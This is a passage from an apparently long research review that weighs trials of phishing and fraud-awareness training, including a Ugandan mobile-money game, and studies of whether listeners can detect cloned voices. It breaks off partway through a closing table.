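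The researchers suspected that the page gave people a false sense of security. In a follow-up survey, 43 per cent of those who remembered the page agreed that it had made them feel safe, and 40 per cent agreed that the company was protecting them from bad emails. Only 151 people completed the survey, so this explanation is tentative. Employees could ignore the training material, so the trial did not test what happens when people have to read it.

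A simple warning above the email worked much better. The researchers randomly divided the same employees into three equal groups. Those who saw a short warning clicked 1,427 times, 64 per cent fewer than the 3,964 clicks among those who saw none. The reduction would probably be smaller in practice, because the company put these warnings only on simulated phishing emails. Staff could have learned that a warning always meant a fake, whereas a real filter would sometimes flag genuine messages.

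Three of the same researchers and two others then tested which part of embedded training might help. In *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024) sent three simulated emails to 4,554 employees over six weeks. Among untrained people who submitted login details at least once, 7.9 per cent did so all three times, compared with 0.7 per cent of those who saw a training page. The difference is large in percentage terms but rests on small numbers, about ten people compared with one.

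Another group received no training page after failing a test, only an email warning that a second failure would mean compulsory training. This group clicked less often than the people who saw the training page, and only 1.5 per cent of those in it who fell for an email did so all three times. The researchers concluded that training works mainly as a reminder. In interviews, employees who had repeatedly failed the tests tended to know the warning signs already but said they had been busy or not paying attention. The warning email also went to the employee's manager, though, so embarrassment may also have helped.

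Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, avoided the problem of people closing the page by having staff at an American financial technology company complete the training before any simulated email arrived. About 6,000 people watched videos and took a quiz, another 6,000 also did interactive exercises, and a control group of 462 had their training after the trial. Each person received one simulated email. In the trained groups 10.5 per cent clicked, compared with 9.8 per cent of the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The difficulty of the email mattered more. People clicked on 7.0 per cent of the easy ones and 15.0 per cent of the hard ones, which had few visible errors and suited the recipient's work. AI can produce phishing emails with these qualities with little effort.

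The trial had 12,511 participants, but its result is imprecise because the control group was small and only about 45 people in it clicked. Allowing for chance, training could have changed the click rate by anything from a fall of about two percentage points to a rise of three and a half, a range that includes the improvement at San Diego. The company also normally trains staff in security every year, so many people in the control group had probably been trained before. The trial could therefore show only that another round of training made no clear difference.

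Baillon, de Bruin and colleagues (2019), in *Informing, simulating experience, or both*, had more encouraging results from an experiment on more than 10,000 employees of a Dutch ministry. Informing people about phishing substantially reduced the share who gave away their password, and so did letting them experience a simulated attack. Doing both had no larger effect. The San Diego trial counted clicks, and training may do more to stop people at the later stage, when a website asks for a password. But in the first Swiss trial, trained employees did worse at both stages.

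### When there is no untrained group

*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, October 2025) reported much better results from compulsory training. The study covered about 1,300 employees at 20 companies with the same owner. Anyone who fell for a simulated email had to complete a short course before returning to normal work. The share of emails that led to an unsafe action fell from 8.5 per cent in January 2024 to an average of about 4.2 per cent in the last three months of the year.

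Compulsory training may have caused some of that fall, but the study had no untrained group to show what would have happened without it. The researchers used 31 different emails, with success rates from zero to 36 per cent, so the mix of emails in a given month could have changed the results considerably. The lowest rate, 2.8 per cent, came in August, when many employees were on holiday. Each new group of staff also pushed the rate up. The researchers randomised who received which emails, which helps in comparing the emails, but everyone was subject to the same training rules.

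Tóth and colleagues also found that about 70 per cent of people who fell for one email did not fall for another, and they took this as evidence that the feedback worked. But most people would not fall twice even if they learned nothing. If each employee received ten emails and always had a 5.1 per cent chance (the study's average) of falling for each one, about 41 per cent would fall for at least one, and 78 per cent of those would fall for only one.

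Training companies advertise even larger improvements. *Security awareness training can curb phishing* (Davison, 2026) reports KnowBe4's finding that organisations in Africa could reduce their susceptibility to phishing by 79 per cent after a year of training. The company analysed 42 million simulated emails worldwide. A sample that large makes the click rates precise, but a fall over time doesn't show how much training contributed.

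Compulsory training could still work better than voluntary training. The best evidence against this from a controlled trial is the second Swiss study, in which people who had to take training after failing twice did no better than similar people who did not have to. But very few employees failed that often, so the study could have missed a useful effect.

### One click among a hundred people

An attacker who sends the same email to many employees may need only one of them to click. Suppose training lowers each person's chance of clicking, p, from 10 to 8 per cent, and people decide independently. The chance that at least one of n people clicks is then 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

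| People who receive the email | At least one click, if p is 10% | At least one click, if p is 8% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 8.0% |
| 5 | 41.0% | 34.1% |
| 20 | 87.8% | 81.1% |
| 100 | 99.997% | 99.976% |

Training does very little to prevent an attack that needs only one click if the email goes to 100 recipients, because at least one of them is almost certain to click with or without training. It would still reduce the expected number of clicks from ten to eight, which saves work if the employer has to secure each affected account separately.

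Employees can also help by reporting suspicious emails. In the 15-month trial, Lain and colleagues gave staff a button for reporting them, and about 10 per cent of the reports of simulated emails arrived within five minutes. They estimated that if 100 employees received the same phishing email, between 8 and 25 would report it. One early report can be enough for the security team to remove the email from everyone else's inbox.

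Ho and colleagues recommend that organisations spend their money on technical protection instead of training. They suggest physical security keys or similar devices for two-factor authentication, and password managers that fill in a password only on the correct website, even if a fake one has fooled the employee. *‘The gap was not the awareness’* (Sataua, 2026) covers a survey in which nearly one in four security professionals said that multi-factor authentication, which includes two-factor, was optional at their company.

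### Protecting a single account

A small improvement is worth more to someone who has only their own account to protect. An attacker can't get into it through a colleague's mistake, so lowering the chance of a click from 10 to 8 per cent removes a fifth of the risk from each email. If a person with $5,000 in an account received one convincing phishing email a year, and one click in ten lost them all the money, the improvement would save an average of $10 a year, or about 16 minutes' work at average earnings. With these invented numbers, a five-minute lesson would pass Herley's test, but an hour-long course would not.

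People who look for a lesson themselves may also learn more than the hospital's employees did, since they are less likely to close it after ten seconds. The workplace trials cannot show how much more, and they did not test consumer fraud education, such as the telephone game that researchers later tried in Uganda.

Even for one person, the risk adds up. Over ten convincing emails, the same improvement lowers the chance of clicking at least once from 65 to only 57 per cent. Someone who expects to receive that many would do better to set up a password manager and two-factor authentication, which can still protect the account after a click.

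## The Uganda trial of a telephone fraud-practice game

The number of people who click on simulated emails is a poor measure of how much money training saves. Researchers in Uganda came closer by asking people, months after their training, whether they had lost money to fraud. Bird and Mazer (2026), in *Building Critical Capabilities to Combat Digital Financial Fraud*, report the results for 27,162 users of mobile money, an account tied to a phone number that lets people hold and send money without a bank. In the training group, 5.7 per cent said they had lost money to fraud in the previous six months, compared with 7.1 per cent in the comparison group.

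Fraud of this kind is common in Uganda. Blackmon, Hochhalter and colleagues (2025) interviewed 1,001 people who used mobile money or similar services for *Financial Consumer Protection Survey (FCPS) Uganda 2025*. In the previous year, someone had tried to trick 61 per cent of them into sharing financial information or authorising a payment, and 9 per cent had lost money. Most attempts came by phone call or text message. Fraudsters most often asked people to reverse a payment or offered them free money.

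### A story played by pressing keys

The training was an audio story that worked on any basic phone and required no reading. Listeners followed Sarah and Robert, a couple with a small business, as callers asked for their PIN, claimed to work for the mobile money company or offered them a prize. At important moments, listeners pressed a key to choose what the couple should do and then heard what happened next. The game had two levels and took 18 minutes on average, according to *How Interactive Storytelling is Protecting Ugandans from Mobile Money Fraud* by Innovations for Poverty Action (IPA), a research organisation that helped to run the trial.

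The story taught a routine called "stop, check, act", which it compared to crossing a street. The routine was to stop and get away from the caller, check with a trusted person or source, and then act, for example by reporting the number. In earlier interviews, fraud victims had told the researchers that callers rushed them and discouraged them from consulting anyone else.

The researchers sorted participants into 24 blocks by language, sex and age, then randomly divided each block into two equal groups, according to the American Economic Association's trial register, the AEA RCT Registry. IPA's *Can Interactive Mobile Phone Games Help Consumers Detect and Prevent Fraud* reports that people in the training group could play the game over three months and earned 1,000 Ugandan shillings (about 27 cents) for each level they completed.

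After the training, the researchers sent a random half of the training group six more voice messages about fraud as reminders. About six weeks later, they sent everyone in the training group seven text messages that summarised the lessons and encouraged people to act on them. To test the effect of texts alone, they also sent some people in the comparison group two texts about checking SIM registrations and reporting complaints.

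### Fewer people reported a loss

The table shows the main results six to nine months after the training.

| Outcome | Comparison group | Training group | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost money to fraud in the past six months | 7.1% | 5.7% | Survey |
| The same, women only | 8.3% | 5.7% | Survey |
| Reported a fraud attempt | 23.2% | 35.6% | Survey |
| Made a formal complaint of any type | 18.7% | 24.7% | Survey |
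| Shared their phone, SIM or PIN | 19.7% | 17.6% | Survey |
| Checked for unknown SIM cards in their name | 21.2% | 24.9% | Survey |
| Saved through mobile money | 37.0% | 39.9% | Survey |
| Complained to the regulator about fraud | 0.7% | about 1.1% | Records |

Accounts of the trial agree on a 20 per cent reduction but disagree on what was reduced. Bird and Mazer write that trained users were "losing 20% less money to fraud". The Global Anti-Scam Alliance's article *What Uganda’s IVR Trial Shows About Practice-Based Scam Prevention* uses that wording in one place and "20% less likely to lose money" in another. The figure almost certainly describes the share of people who lost money, which fell by one fifth, from 7.1 to 5.7 per cent. The total amount lost would have fallen by the same proportion only if victims in both groups lost similar sums. If the game mostly prevented small losses,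 it saved less than 20 per cent of the money.

Most of the benefit seems to have gone to women. If half the participants were women, the figures in the table imply that the share of men who lost money fell only from 5.9 to 5.7 per cent. In the comparison group, women lost money more often than men, and the training seems to have closed that gap.

The estimate of the overall effect is also less precise than one might expect from a trial this large, because few people in either group lost money. Even if all 27,162 participants answered the survey, the true reduction could plausibly be between 0.8 and 2.0 percentage points.

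The training does not appear to have frightened people away from mobile money. People in the training group saved more, used mobile money credit more (by 2.3 percentage points) and were more likely to say that the platform felt safer (by 5.3 points). These answers suggest that the training did not make people more suspicious in general, though they don't show how people responded to genuine calls from their provider.

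### Survey answers and complaint records

Every result in the table except the last is self-reported. People in the training group had earned money by listening to a story about fraud, and they knew which answers reflected well on them. Some may have kept quiet about a loss. In the survey by Blackmon and colleagues, 70 per cent of fraud victims said they had felt embarrassed or ashamed. Training could also have led people to report more fraud, by helping them recognise frauds they would otherwise have mistaken for unexplained fees.

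The complaints data came from the records of Uganda's communications regulator, so they do not have this weakness. The share of people who complained about fraud rose by 0.36 percentage points from 0.7 per cent. Bird and Mazer call this a 67 per cent increase, although 0.36 is about half of 0.7. In a group of about 13,600 people, that is about 49 extra complainants. In a conference abstract, *Building critical capabilities against digital deception* (2026), the researchers interpret the increase as a greater willingness to report fraud, because the survey gave no sign that the training group had suffered more of it. The records are good evidence that the training changed what some people did, but they cannot confirm that people lost less money.

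Survey dropout could have greatly distorted the result. IPA describes plans for surveys one month and seven months after the game, but Bird and Mazer's brief gives no response rate. In a group of 13,600, a fall of 1.4 percentage points is about 190 people. If victims in the training group were less willing to answer the survey than victims in the comparison group, a few hundred missing answers could create the whole effect. If they were more willing, the missing answers could hide a larger effect.

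The brief is clearer about people who did not finish the game. About 78 per cent of the training group (10,656 people) chose to play, and 93 per cent of those completed both levels, so close to 73 per cent of the group finished. Comparing only those who finished with the comparison group would have raised the same self-selection problem as in the San Diego trial. Bird and Mazer seem to have avoided this, because their national projection applies a fall of about 1.4 points to every user they could reach, while assuming that 72.7 per cent finish the game. That would make the 1.4 points an average over everyone assigned to the training, and the effect on those who finished would be about 1.9 points if nobody else benefited.

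Among people who had not played the game, text messages raised scores on an index of fraud knowledge, attitudes and practices by 0.026 standard deviations, too little to distinguish from zero. People who received only the texts also filed slightly fewer complaints of all kinds with the regulator than people who received nothing. Bird and Mazer conclude that reminders help people use skills they already have but can't teach them new ones.

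The trial supports only part of that conclusion. It shows that a couple of texts were not enough on their own. But everyone in the training group also received texts after playing the game. Bird and Mazer describe the two groups' messages as the same, while IPA reports that the training group received seven and the comparison group two. The fall in losses is therefore the effect of the game and the texts together, and the trial cannot show how well the game would have worked alone.

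### Twenty-one hours of listening to prevent one loss

A reduction of 1.4 percentage points means that about 71 people had to receive the training for one of them to avoid a loss over six months. At 18 minutes each, they would spend about 21 hours listening in total. Some would never finish the game, but more than half of the players repeated it, which roughly makes up the difference. Given the uncertainty in the effect, the total could be from 15 to 37 hours.

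The victims Blackmon and colleagues interviewed had lost a median of $22 the last time someone defrauded them. Preventing one such loss with 21 hours of listening saves about $1.03 an hour. Whether that is a good use of people's time depends on what else they could do with it. The $22 was 23 per cent of the median monthly household income in the survey, so that income was about $96. If one person earned it all in a full-time job, an hour of their time would be worth about 55 cents. The listening time would then be worth about $12 for every $22 saved, so the game would pass Herley's test.

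That calculation leaves out the payments to players. They could earn 54 cents for finishing both levels, which would come to about $28 for every loss prevented, more than the median victim lost. Paying people to play may be reasonable in a trial, but it would be hard to justify for a whole country at this rate.

### Ratios that count only delivery

Bird and Mazer's own estimates are far more favourable. They expect that training Uganda's 11.4 million reachable mobile money users with the game would prevent between 160,000 and 205,000 cases of fraud a year, saving $3.5 million to $4.5 million at $22 a case. If phone companies carried the calls and texts for free (zero-rating), the training would cost $30,000 a year and the benefits would be 117 to 150 times the cost. At commercial rates, it would cost $789,000 and the benefits would be 4.4 to 5.7 times the cost.

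These ratios include the cost of delivering the game but not the time people spend playing it. If 72.7 per cent of 11.4 million people listened for 18 minutes, they would spend about 2.5 million hours, worth $1.4 million at 55 cents an hour. Including this time lowers the benefits to between 2.5 and 3.2 times the cost with zero-rating, and between 1.6 and 2.1 times at commercial rates. The return is still worthwhile, but much more ordinary. Free delivery also matters less than the brief suggests, because most of the cost is the listeners' time.

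Paying everyone who finished would cost another $4.5 million, as much as the highest estimate of the savings. An economist would not add this to the value of people's time, because the payment compensates them for that time, but someone would still have to fund it. Fewer people might finish without payment, and the trial did not test how many would. IPA says the game cost $150,000 or less to develop and test, which is small by comparison.

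The lower estimate of 160,000 cases is about 1.4 per cent of 11.4 million, so Bird and Mazer appear to count one six-month reduction as the benefit for a whole year. If the effect lasted all year, the savings would be twice as large as estimated.

### Longer effects and larger losses

The $22 may also be too low because it is a median, and a few large losses can raise the average well above the median. Blackmon and colleagues found an average loss of $5.54 a year across everyone they interviewed, including those who lost nothing. Since 9 per cent had lost money that year, the average victim lost about $62. IPA's projection that training a million people would prevent 14,000 losses and save $546,000 implies $39 per victim. The survey covered people in markets in four districts and was not representative of Ugandans as a whole, and none of these figures comes from the trial's participants.

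The table shows how much money each hour of listening would save under different assumptions.

| How long the effect lasts | $22 per loss | $39 per loss | $62 per loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | $1.03 | $1.82 | $2.89 |
| One year | $2.05 | $3.64 | $5.79 |
| Two years | $4.11 | $7.28 | $11.57 |

With average losses of $62 and an effect lasting a year, the game would save more than ten times the value of the time people spend on it, at 55 cents an hour. The trial supports the first row reasonably well but doesn't settle the others. Participants reported their losses over six months, so the result is an average for that period and doesn't show whether the effect was fading by the end.

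Americans earn more for their time than Ugandans do, but they also lose more to fraud. According to Federal Reserve figures, unrecovered losses from fraud other than credit card fraud were about $234 per adult in 2024. Preventing a fifth of that would save $47 a year, about four times the value of 18 minutes at average US earnings. However, a few very large losses make up most of the American total. Practising how to refuse a stranger who asks for a PIN may do little to protect someone who has spent months getting to know a fake investment adviser.

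### How quickly training wears off

A single lesson can have a large effect that disappears within months. *Can Educational Interventions Reduce Susceptibility to Financial Fraud?* (Burke, Kieffer and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with 1,976 adults from a nationally representative American panel. One group watched a three-minute video about five techniques that investment fraudsters use, such as promising enormous returns and pressing people to act quickly. Another group read the same information, and a control group had no lesson. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 10, how likely they would be to invest in two fraudulent offers and one genuine one.

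Immediately afterwards, the control group rated the fraudulent offers 5.41 on average, while the video group rated them 3.21 and the text group 3.03. Ratings of the genuine offer differed much less, at 5.14 in the control group, 4.80 in the video group and 4.51 in the text group. The lessons had mostly made people better at telling the offers apart, but also slightly more suspicious of both kinds. Six months later, the control group rated the fraudulent offers 5.8 and people who had seen only one lesson rated them 5.6 or 5.7, a difference that could be due to chance.

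Half of the trained participants were due a reminder after three months, in the form of a full second lesson in whichever format they had not yet seen. At six months, this group rated the fraudulent offers 5.2 and rated the genuine offers about the same as the control group did. After the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics, the effect was 0.55 points, about a quarter of the effect immediately after the first lesson.

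Burke and colleagues conclude that the benefit lasts for at least three months after a reminder. But the people who had the reminder were tested three months after their last lesson, and everyone else six months after theirs. No group had a single lesson three months before the test, so the second lesson may have helped only because it was more recent. Either way, someone relying on short lessons like these would probably need to repeat them several times a year. Four three-minute lessons a year would take 12 minutes, much less than the minute a day that Herley objected to.

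The reminder mainly helped people who scored higher on tests of reasoning and financial knowledge. The researchers found no clear benefit for the lowest-scoring third. Six months later, people in the bottom third for reasoning who had only read the text were slightly more optimistic about the fraudulent offers than similar people in the control group. Burke and colleagues point out that better-informed people invest more and may attract more investment fraud, so helping them could still prevent large losses. But at six months, every group preferred the fraudulent offers to the genuine ones.

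The effects in Uganda appear to have lasted longer than those Burke and colleagues found, but the two studies are only roughly comparable. The Ugandan lesson was six times as long, made people practise their responses, and was followed by texts or voice messages. Burke and colleagues also measured interest in mock offers, and a lesson's effect on that interest may fade faster than a habit such as refusing to share a PIN.

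*ShieldUp!* (Roy, Narsi G and Mukherjee, 2025) tested a mobile game on 3,000 people in India and checked its effects after 21 days. The game is a form of inoculation, training that exposes people to weakened examples of manipulation and explains how they work. Players spent about 15 minutes in simulated scams that used tactics such as urgency, false authority and small requests that grow into larger ones. The designers taught tactics because scammers reuse them in new schemes, whereas lessons about a particular scam soon go out of date.

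Players became better at identifying scams than people who spent ten minutes on ordinary awareness videos and safety tips, and better than people who played an unrelated dinosaur game. Roy and colleagues report that the improvement persisted after 21 days. But their design called for following up only the fraud-game and awareness-video groups, so the later test can show whether the game still worked better than the videos and tips, but not how either compared with no training by then.

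### Better judgement or more suspicion

Roy and colleagues tested people on five scams and five genuine situations, which is more informative than only counting the scams they spotted. Straight after training, people in both the game and video groups were more suspicious of some genuine offers, such as cashback rewards and shopping discounts. Three weeks later, this suspicion had faded, but the game's players were still better at spotting scams. This suggests that the players' sensitivity, their ability to tell scams from genuine offers, had improved.

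Practice with feedback has also worked for emails from imposters. The Center for Retirement Research's *People Can Spot a Scam After Seeing Fakes* describes an experiment by Clifford Robb and Stephen Wendel with more than 1,000 people. One group judged a mixture of scams and genuine messages, including some that appeared to come from the Social Security Administration. Participants could inspect the sender or click on the links, and after each answer they learned whether they were right and what to look for. The training took less than five minutes and significantly improved their ability to recognise scams in a test days later. Reading advice about imposters or the agency's own warnings did not significantly improve people's ability to recognise scams.

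A later, similar experiment found no improvement in judgement. In *Spot the Scam* (Alberts, Espiritu and Castel, 2026), 106 students and 108 older adults each judged 24 emails, half of them scams. One group then read about common warning signs and had to click on them in three scam emails. Another group only read about the signs, and a control group did neither. Everyone then judged 24 new emails. Neither age group got better at telling scams from genuine emails. Both kinds of training just made people more likely to label any email a scam.

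The difference may lie in what people practised. Robb and Wendel's participants judged genuine emails as well as scams and learned from their mistakes on both. Alberts and colleagues' participants practised only on scams, so they had no chance to learn to recognise safe messages. The later study was also much smaller, with roughly 70 people per group, and could have missed a modest improvement.

Alberts and colleagues suggest that extra caution may still help protect people. It might help if people respond to doubtful messages by calling the organisation on a known number. But if they ignore doubtful messages, they will miss genuine ones too.

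### Letters to people who had already lost money

Targeting advice at recent victims may save a lot of time. The US Postal Inspection Service, which investigates mail crime, worked with researchers to send fraud warnings to people who had recently lost money to mail scams. According to NAPSA (2025), an American association for adult protective services, most victims of these scams are estimated to be over 50, and the risk of being scammed again rises with age.

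*Calling All Fraud Fighters!* (Langton, DeLiema and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 2,253 people, some of whom received mailings that addressed the reasons victims respond to scams and encouraged recipients to resist and report mail fraud. Over the next four months, the researchers observed whether people responded to real scams in the post. The share who responded was five percentage points lower in the group that received the mailings than in the group that received nothing.

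At that rate, one person stops responding for every 20 who receive the mailings. If each person spends five minutes reading them, preventing one repeat victim takes a total of an hour and 40 minutes, compared with 21 hours in Uganda. The outcomes differ, since replying to a scam letter may cost very little or lead to a long series of payments. The estimate is also imprecise, and the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from half a percentage point to more than nine. But the difference in time fits Herley's argument for directing advice to those who most need it.

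Telephone warnings have shown promise with the same kind of audience. Burke and colleagues summarise a 2014 experiment in which Scheibe and colleagues called past fraud victims to warn them about particular scams. Two to four weeks later, they were better at resisting telemarketing pitches, especially for the scam they had been warned about. However, the calls took a lot of staff time, and recent victims may listen more closely to warnings than other people do. Calling only past victims also misses people who are about to be defrauded for the first time.

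### Few trials measured actual fraud

Most of these experiments tested how people responded to examples that researchers had prepared.

| Trial | Participants | What the researchers measured | Latest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird and Mazer | 27,162 mobile money users | Losses that people reported, and complaints on record | 6 to 9 months |
| Langton and colleagues | 2,253 recent victims | Responses to real mail scams | 4 months |
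| Burke and colleagues | 1,976 American adults | Interest in mock investment offers | 6 months |
| Roy and colleagues | 3,000 people in India | Answers about ten scenarios | 21 days |
| Robb and Wendel | More than 1,000 people | Judgements of emails | Days |
| Alberts and colleagues | 214 students and older adults | Judgements of emails | Immediately |
| Scheibe and colleagues | Past fraud victims | Responses to telephone pitches | 2 to 4 weeks |

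Only the Ugandan trial measured whether people lost money, and it relied on their own reports. The postal trial observed people's behaviour directly, but responding to a scam does not always mean losing money. The experiments that used mock investment offers, scenarios or emails show what people can do when they are calm and know they are being tested. A victim who believes a relative is in danger may know the right answer and still send money.

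None of these seven trials compared AI-generated deception with other kinds or tested people on a cloned voice. Burke and colleagues adapted their fraudulent offers from older schemes, and Alberts and colleagues took their emails from personal inboxes, earlier research and websites that collect phishing examples. Some of the fraudsters who contacted people in Uganda may have used AI, but the results do not distinguish those cases from the rest. *ImmuniFraug*, a training programme for undergraduates, comes closer to AI-enabled fraud because its simulated scammer adapts to what the student writes. *ImmuniFraug* (2026) lists greater vigilance towards AI-generated fraud among the effects of the training, but students feeling more vigilant does not show that they became harder to deceive.

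AI will probably weaken some of these lessons more than others. Alberts and colleagues taught people to look for misspellings, which scammers can now easily avoid. Pressure to act quickly is harder for scammers to give up, because it stops victims from checking. "Stop, check, act" should also remain more useful because it relies on verification, though it only works if people are suspicious enough to stop.

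## Listening tests with cloned voices

People who get a suspicious call can listen for signs that the voice is artificial. The largest test of this ability so far, Müller and Choong's *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026), drew on 35,532 judgments from 1,768 people who played an online game. In each round, players heard a clip of English speech, replayed it as often as they liked and decided whether it was real or fake. They then learned whether they were right. About half the clips were genuine. The rest came from 138 speech systems, some of which turn text into speech while others convert one speaker's voice into another's. Systems that had fooled many earlier players came up more often.

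Müller and other colleagues ran the same game in 2021 with 472 people and 13 older systems. Players in 2026 caught almost as many fakes but mistook many more genuine recordings for fakes.

| | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes correctly identified | 72.9% | 71.2% |
| Genuine recordings correctly identified | 72.7% | 64.1% |
| Sensitivity (d′), calculated from these rates | 1.21 | 0.92 |

### Lower sensitivity and more suspicion

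Müller and Choong's figures imply that people have become both more distrustful of real speech and worse at hearing the flaws in synthetic speech, although the researchers conclude that only the distrust has changed. The 2026 players rejected 35.9 per cent of genuine recordings and caught 71.2 per cent of the fakes. If they had been as good at telling fake speech from real as the 2021 players, they would have caught about 80 per cent of the fakes at that rejection rate.

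If only sensitivity had fallen, accuracy would have dropped to about 68 per cent on both fakes and genuine recordings. The rest of the change came from players answering "fake" more readily, which raised accuracy on fakes to 71 per cent and lowered it on genuine speech to 64. By this estimate, lower sensitivity explains about five of the 8.6 points that players lost on genuine speech, and response bias explains the other three or four.

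The two groups of players are hard to compare, though. Both were anonymous volunteers who found the website, and some people may have played both times. The 2026 game also used different genuine recordings. If these sounded odder than the earlier ones, players would have rejected more of them even without becoming more distrustful.

Better fakes can also make people doubt genuine voices. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) played the same 40 genuine recordings to two groups of 50 people. The group that heard them mixed with generic artificial voices judged 81 per cent of the genuine recordings human, compared with only 62 per cent in the group that heard them mixed with voice clones. Both groups took part on the same day, so a change in public attitudes can't have caused this gap. It is more than twice the fall in accuracy on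 genuine speech between the two games, so the better fakes in the 2026 game could explain the whole fall. Playing the 2021 clips to new listeners would help to show whether people have become more suspicious in general.

Whatever the cause, people who expect convincing fakes reject many genuine voices. On the phone, they might hang up on a relative who needs help.

### The systems that fooled people most

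The average for all fakes hides large differences between types of system.

| Source of the clip | Players who answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Commercial services, such as ElevenLabs | 61.3% |
| Language models that generate speech piece by piece, much as a chatbot generates text | 65.9% |
| Older "sequence-to-sequence" systems | 75.4% |
| "Flow-matching" systems | 76.8% |
| ASVspoof 5, a research collection of fakes | 85.9% |
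| Genuine recordings | 64.1% |

Criminals can choose which system to use, and commercial services are cheap and easy to get. The 61.3 per cent figure is therefore a better guide to the risk than the overall 71.2 per cent. Combined with the players' accuracy on genuine speech, it gives a d′ of only about 0.65.

In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) found almost the same accuracy in a more controlled test. They used ElevenLabs to clone 220 people, each from two short recordings, and asked 300 listeners to judge clips one at a time. The listeners correctly labelled 60.8 per cent of the clones and 67.4 per cent of the genuine voices.

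The listeners in the experiment by Lavan and colleagues did even worse, with an average d′ of 0.10 for clones, hardly better than guessing. The researchers made each clone from about four minutes of the person's speech. They also removed breaths and background noise from every clip, genuine or cloned, which eliminated some differences that a listener might hear on a call.

### Practice, age and expertise

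Players of the online game improved a little with practice. Accuracy was 67.0 per cent in the first five rounds and 71.0 per cent after more than 15, and it stopped rising after about 20 rounds. Some of this gain may have come from weaker players giving up sooner, because only 136 of the 1,768 players reached round 50.

Self-rated computer skill made little difference. Players who gave themselves the top score had a median accuracy of about 72 per cent, compared with 67 per cent for everyone else. Native English speakers had no significant advantage. Accuracy showed no clear trend with age, but the comparison covered only players aged 18 to 49, which left out the older people who lose the largest sums to fraud. In the 2021 game, older players had done worse and native speakers better. Barrington and colleagues included listeners aged up to 77 and found no significant effect of age, although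 their listeners' average age was 35.

Simply hearing labelled examples does not seem to help people much in recognising cloned voices. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, tested 30 Mandarin speakers before and after they heard 12 minutes of stories labelled "human" or "AI". For the better of two kinds of clone, d′, a measure of how well listeners told real voices from cloned ones, rose from 0.27 to 0.34, which could easily be due to chance. Participants became much more likely to answer "AI", perhaps because they had noticed that two thirds of the voices were artificial. Alberts and colleagues found something similar with scam emails, where training also increased suspicion without improving judgement.

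With only 30 participants, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. Participants' recorded brain activity differed between human and artificial speech after training but not before. Longer training might help people use these differences to answer more accurately, though nobody in this experiment had learned to do so. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026) reports modest gains in other experiments that used examples or lists of warning signs.

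### Recognising a relative's voice

In a family-emergency scam, a cloned voice has to sound like the right person more than it has to sound perfectly natural. A parent who gets a call from a crying son will judge whether it is really him by comparing the voice with the one they remember, and may never consider whether a computer produced it. The parent can also easily blame any odd sounds on the tears or a bad line.

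Barrington and colleagues played pairs of clips to 304 people and asked whether the same person was speaking in both, without mentioning that some of the voices might be artificial. When one clip was genuine and the other was a clone of the same speaker, listeners said the speaker was the same about 80 per cent of the time.

In *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) asked 1,290 listeners a similar question about 100 public figures, using clones from another commercial service. The listeners accepted only 59 per cent of the clones, but they also accepted only 69 per cent of genuine recordings of the same person made on another occasion.

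| Second clip in the pair | "Same person", Barrington and colleagues (median listener) | "Same person", Tang and Groh (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Same person, another genuine recording | 100% | 69% |
| Same person, clone | 83% | 59% |
| Different person, genuine recording | 11% | 26% |

The two studies' headline figures differ, but in both, the clone came roughly four fifths of the way from sounding like a different person to sounding like the same one. Barrington and colleagues probably got higher scores for genuine pairs because each speaker recorded a set of prompts through the same web application, whereas Tang and Groh took their clips from interviews and podcasts, in which the same voice can sound quite different.

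Parents know their children's voices much better than these listeners knew the speakers. Even with public figures, listeners failed to name the speaker in 78 per cent of judgments. A parent might notice an unfamiliar accent or turn of phrase in a clone. But according to Tang and Groh, earlier research shows that people who know a voice are less likely to mistake two recordings of it for two different speakers. Parents have heard their children hoarse, tired and upset, so they may make allowances for a clone that sounds slightly wrong. Neither study tested clones on the speakers' families, so the 80 and 59 per cent figures may be too high or too low for a real emergency call.

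### Artificial voices reading scam scripts

*Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) tested listeners on the openings of four scam calls, whereas most listening tests use ordinary sentences. The calls were about a compromised bank account, a tax problem, a lottery win and a game-show prize. Two artificial voices and two men read the same scripts in calm and urgent tones, making 16 clips of 10 to 15 seconds. The 22 listeners correctly identified the source of the voice 37.5 per cent of the time.

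This seems worse than guessing, but listeners could also answer "uncertain", which the researchers counted as wrong. Their measure of sensitivity is more informative, and it was about zero. The most common answer was "human" for six of the eight artificial clips. Listeners also often mistook the men for machines, possibly because the men were reading scripted hesitations. The nine listeners who had taken cybersecurity training got an average of 9.6 of the 16 clips wrong, about as many as the others.

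The test was small and used generic voices that didn't imitate anyone the listeners knew, but it does show a basic problem with listening for artificial speech. All 16 clips were scams, so a listener who correctly recognised a human voice would still have been talking to a criminal. Honest companies also use artificial voices, so a listener could mistake a genuine call for a scam. One participant decided that a clip must be the bank's own automated customer service.

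### What it means when a call sounds fake

Because most calls are genuine, even a fairly good listener will mostly raise false alarms. Suppose one call in a thousand uses a fake voice and a listener is as accurate as the 2026 players. In a million calls, the listener would correctly judge 712 of the 1,000 fake calls to be fake, but would also wrongly judge 358,641 of the 999,000 genuine calls (35.9 per cent) to be fake. Only about 0.2 per cent of the calls the listener judged fake would actually be fake.

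More generally, if p is the share of calls that are fake, the share of fake-sounding calls that really are fake is:

0.712p / (0.712p + 0.359(1 − p))

In practice, people who expect few fakes would not reject a third of their calls. But a more trusting listener who was equally good at telling real voices from cloned ones would catch far fewer fakes. If they wrongly rejected only 1 per cent of genuine calls, they would catch about 8 per cent of the fake ones, and more than 99 per cent of the calls they rejected would still be genuine.

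Fakes are probably much more common among calls that urgently ask for money. Nobody knows how common, so the shares in the first column below are only examples.

| Share of calls that are fake | Share of fake-sounding calls that are fake | Share of genuine-sounding calls that are fake |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.04% |
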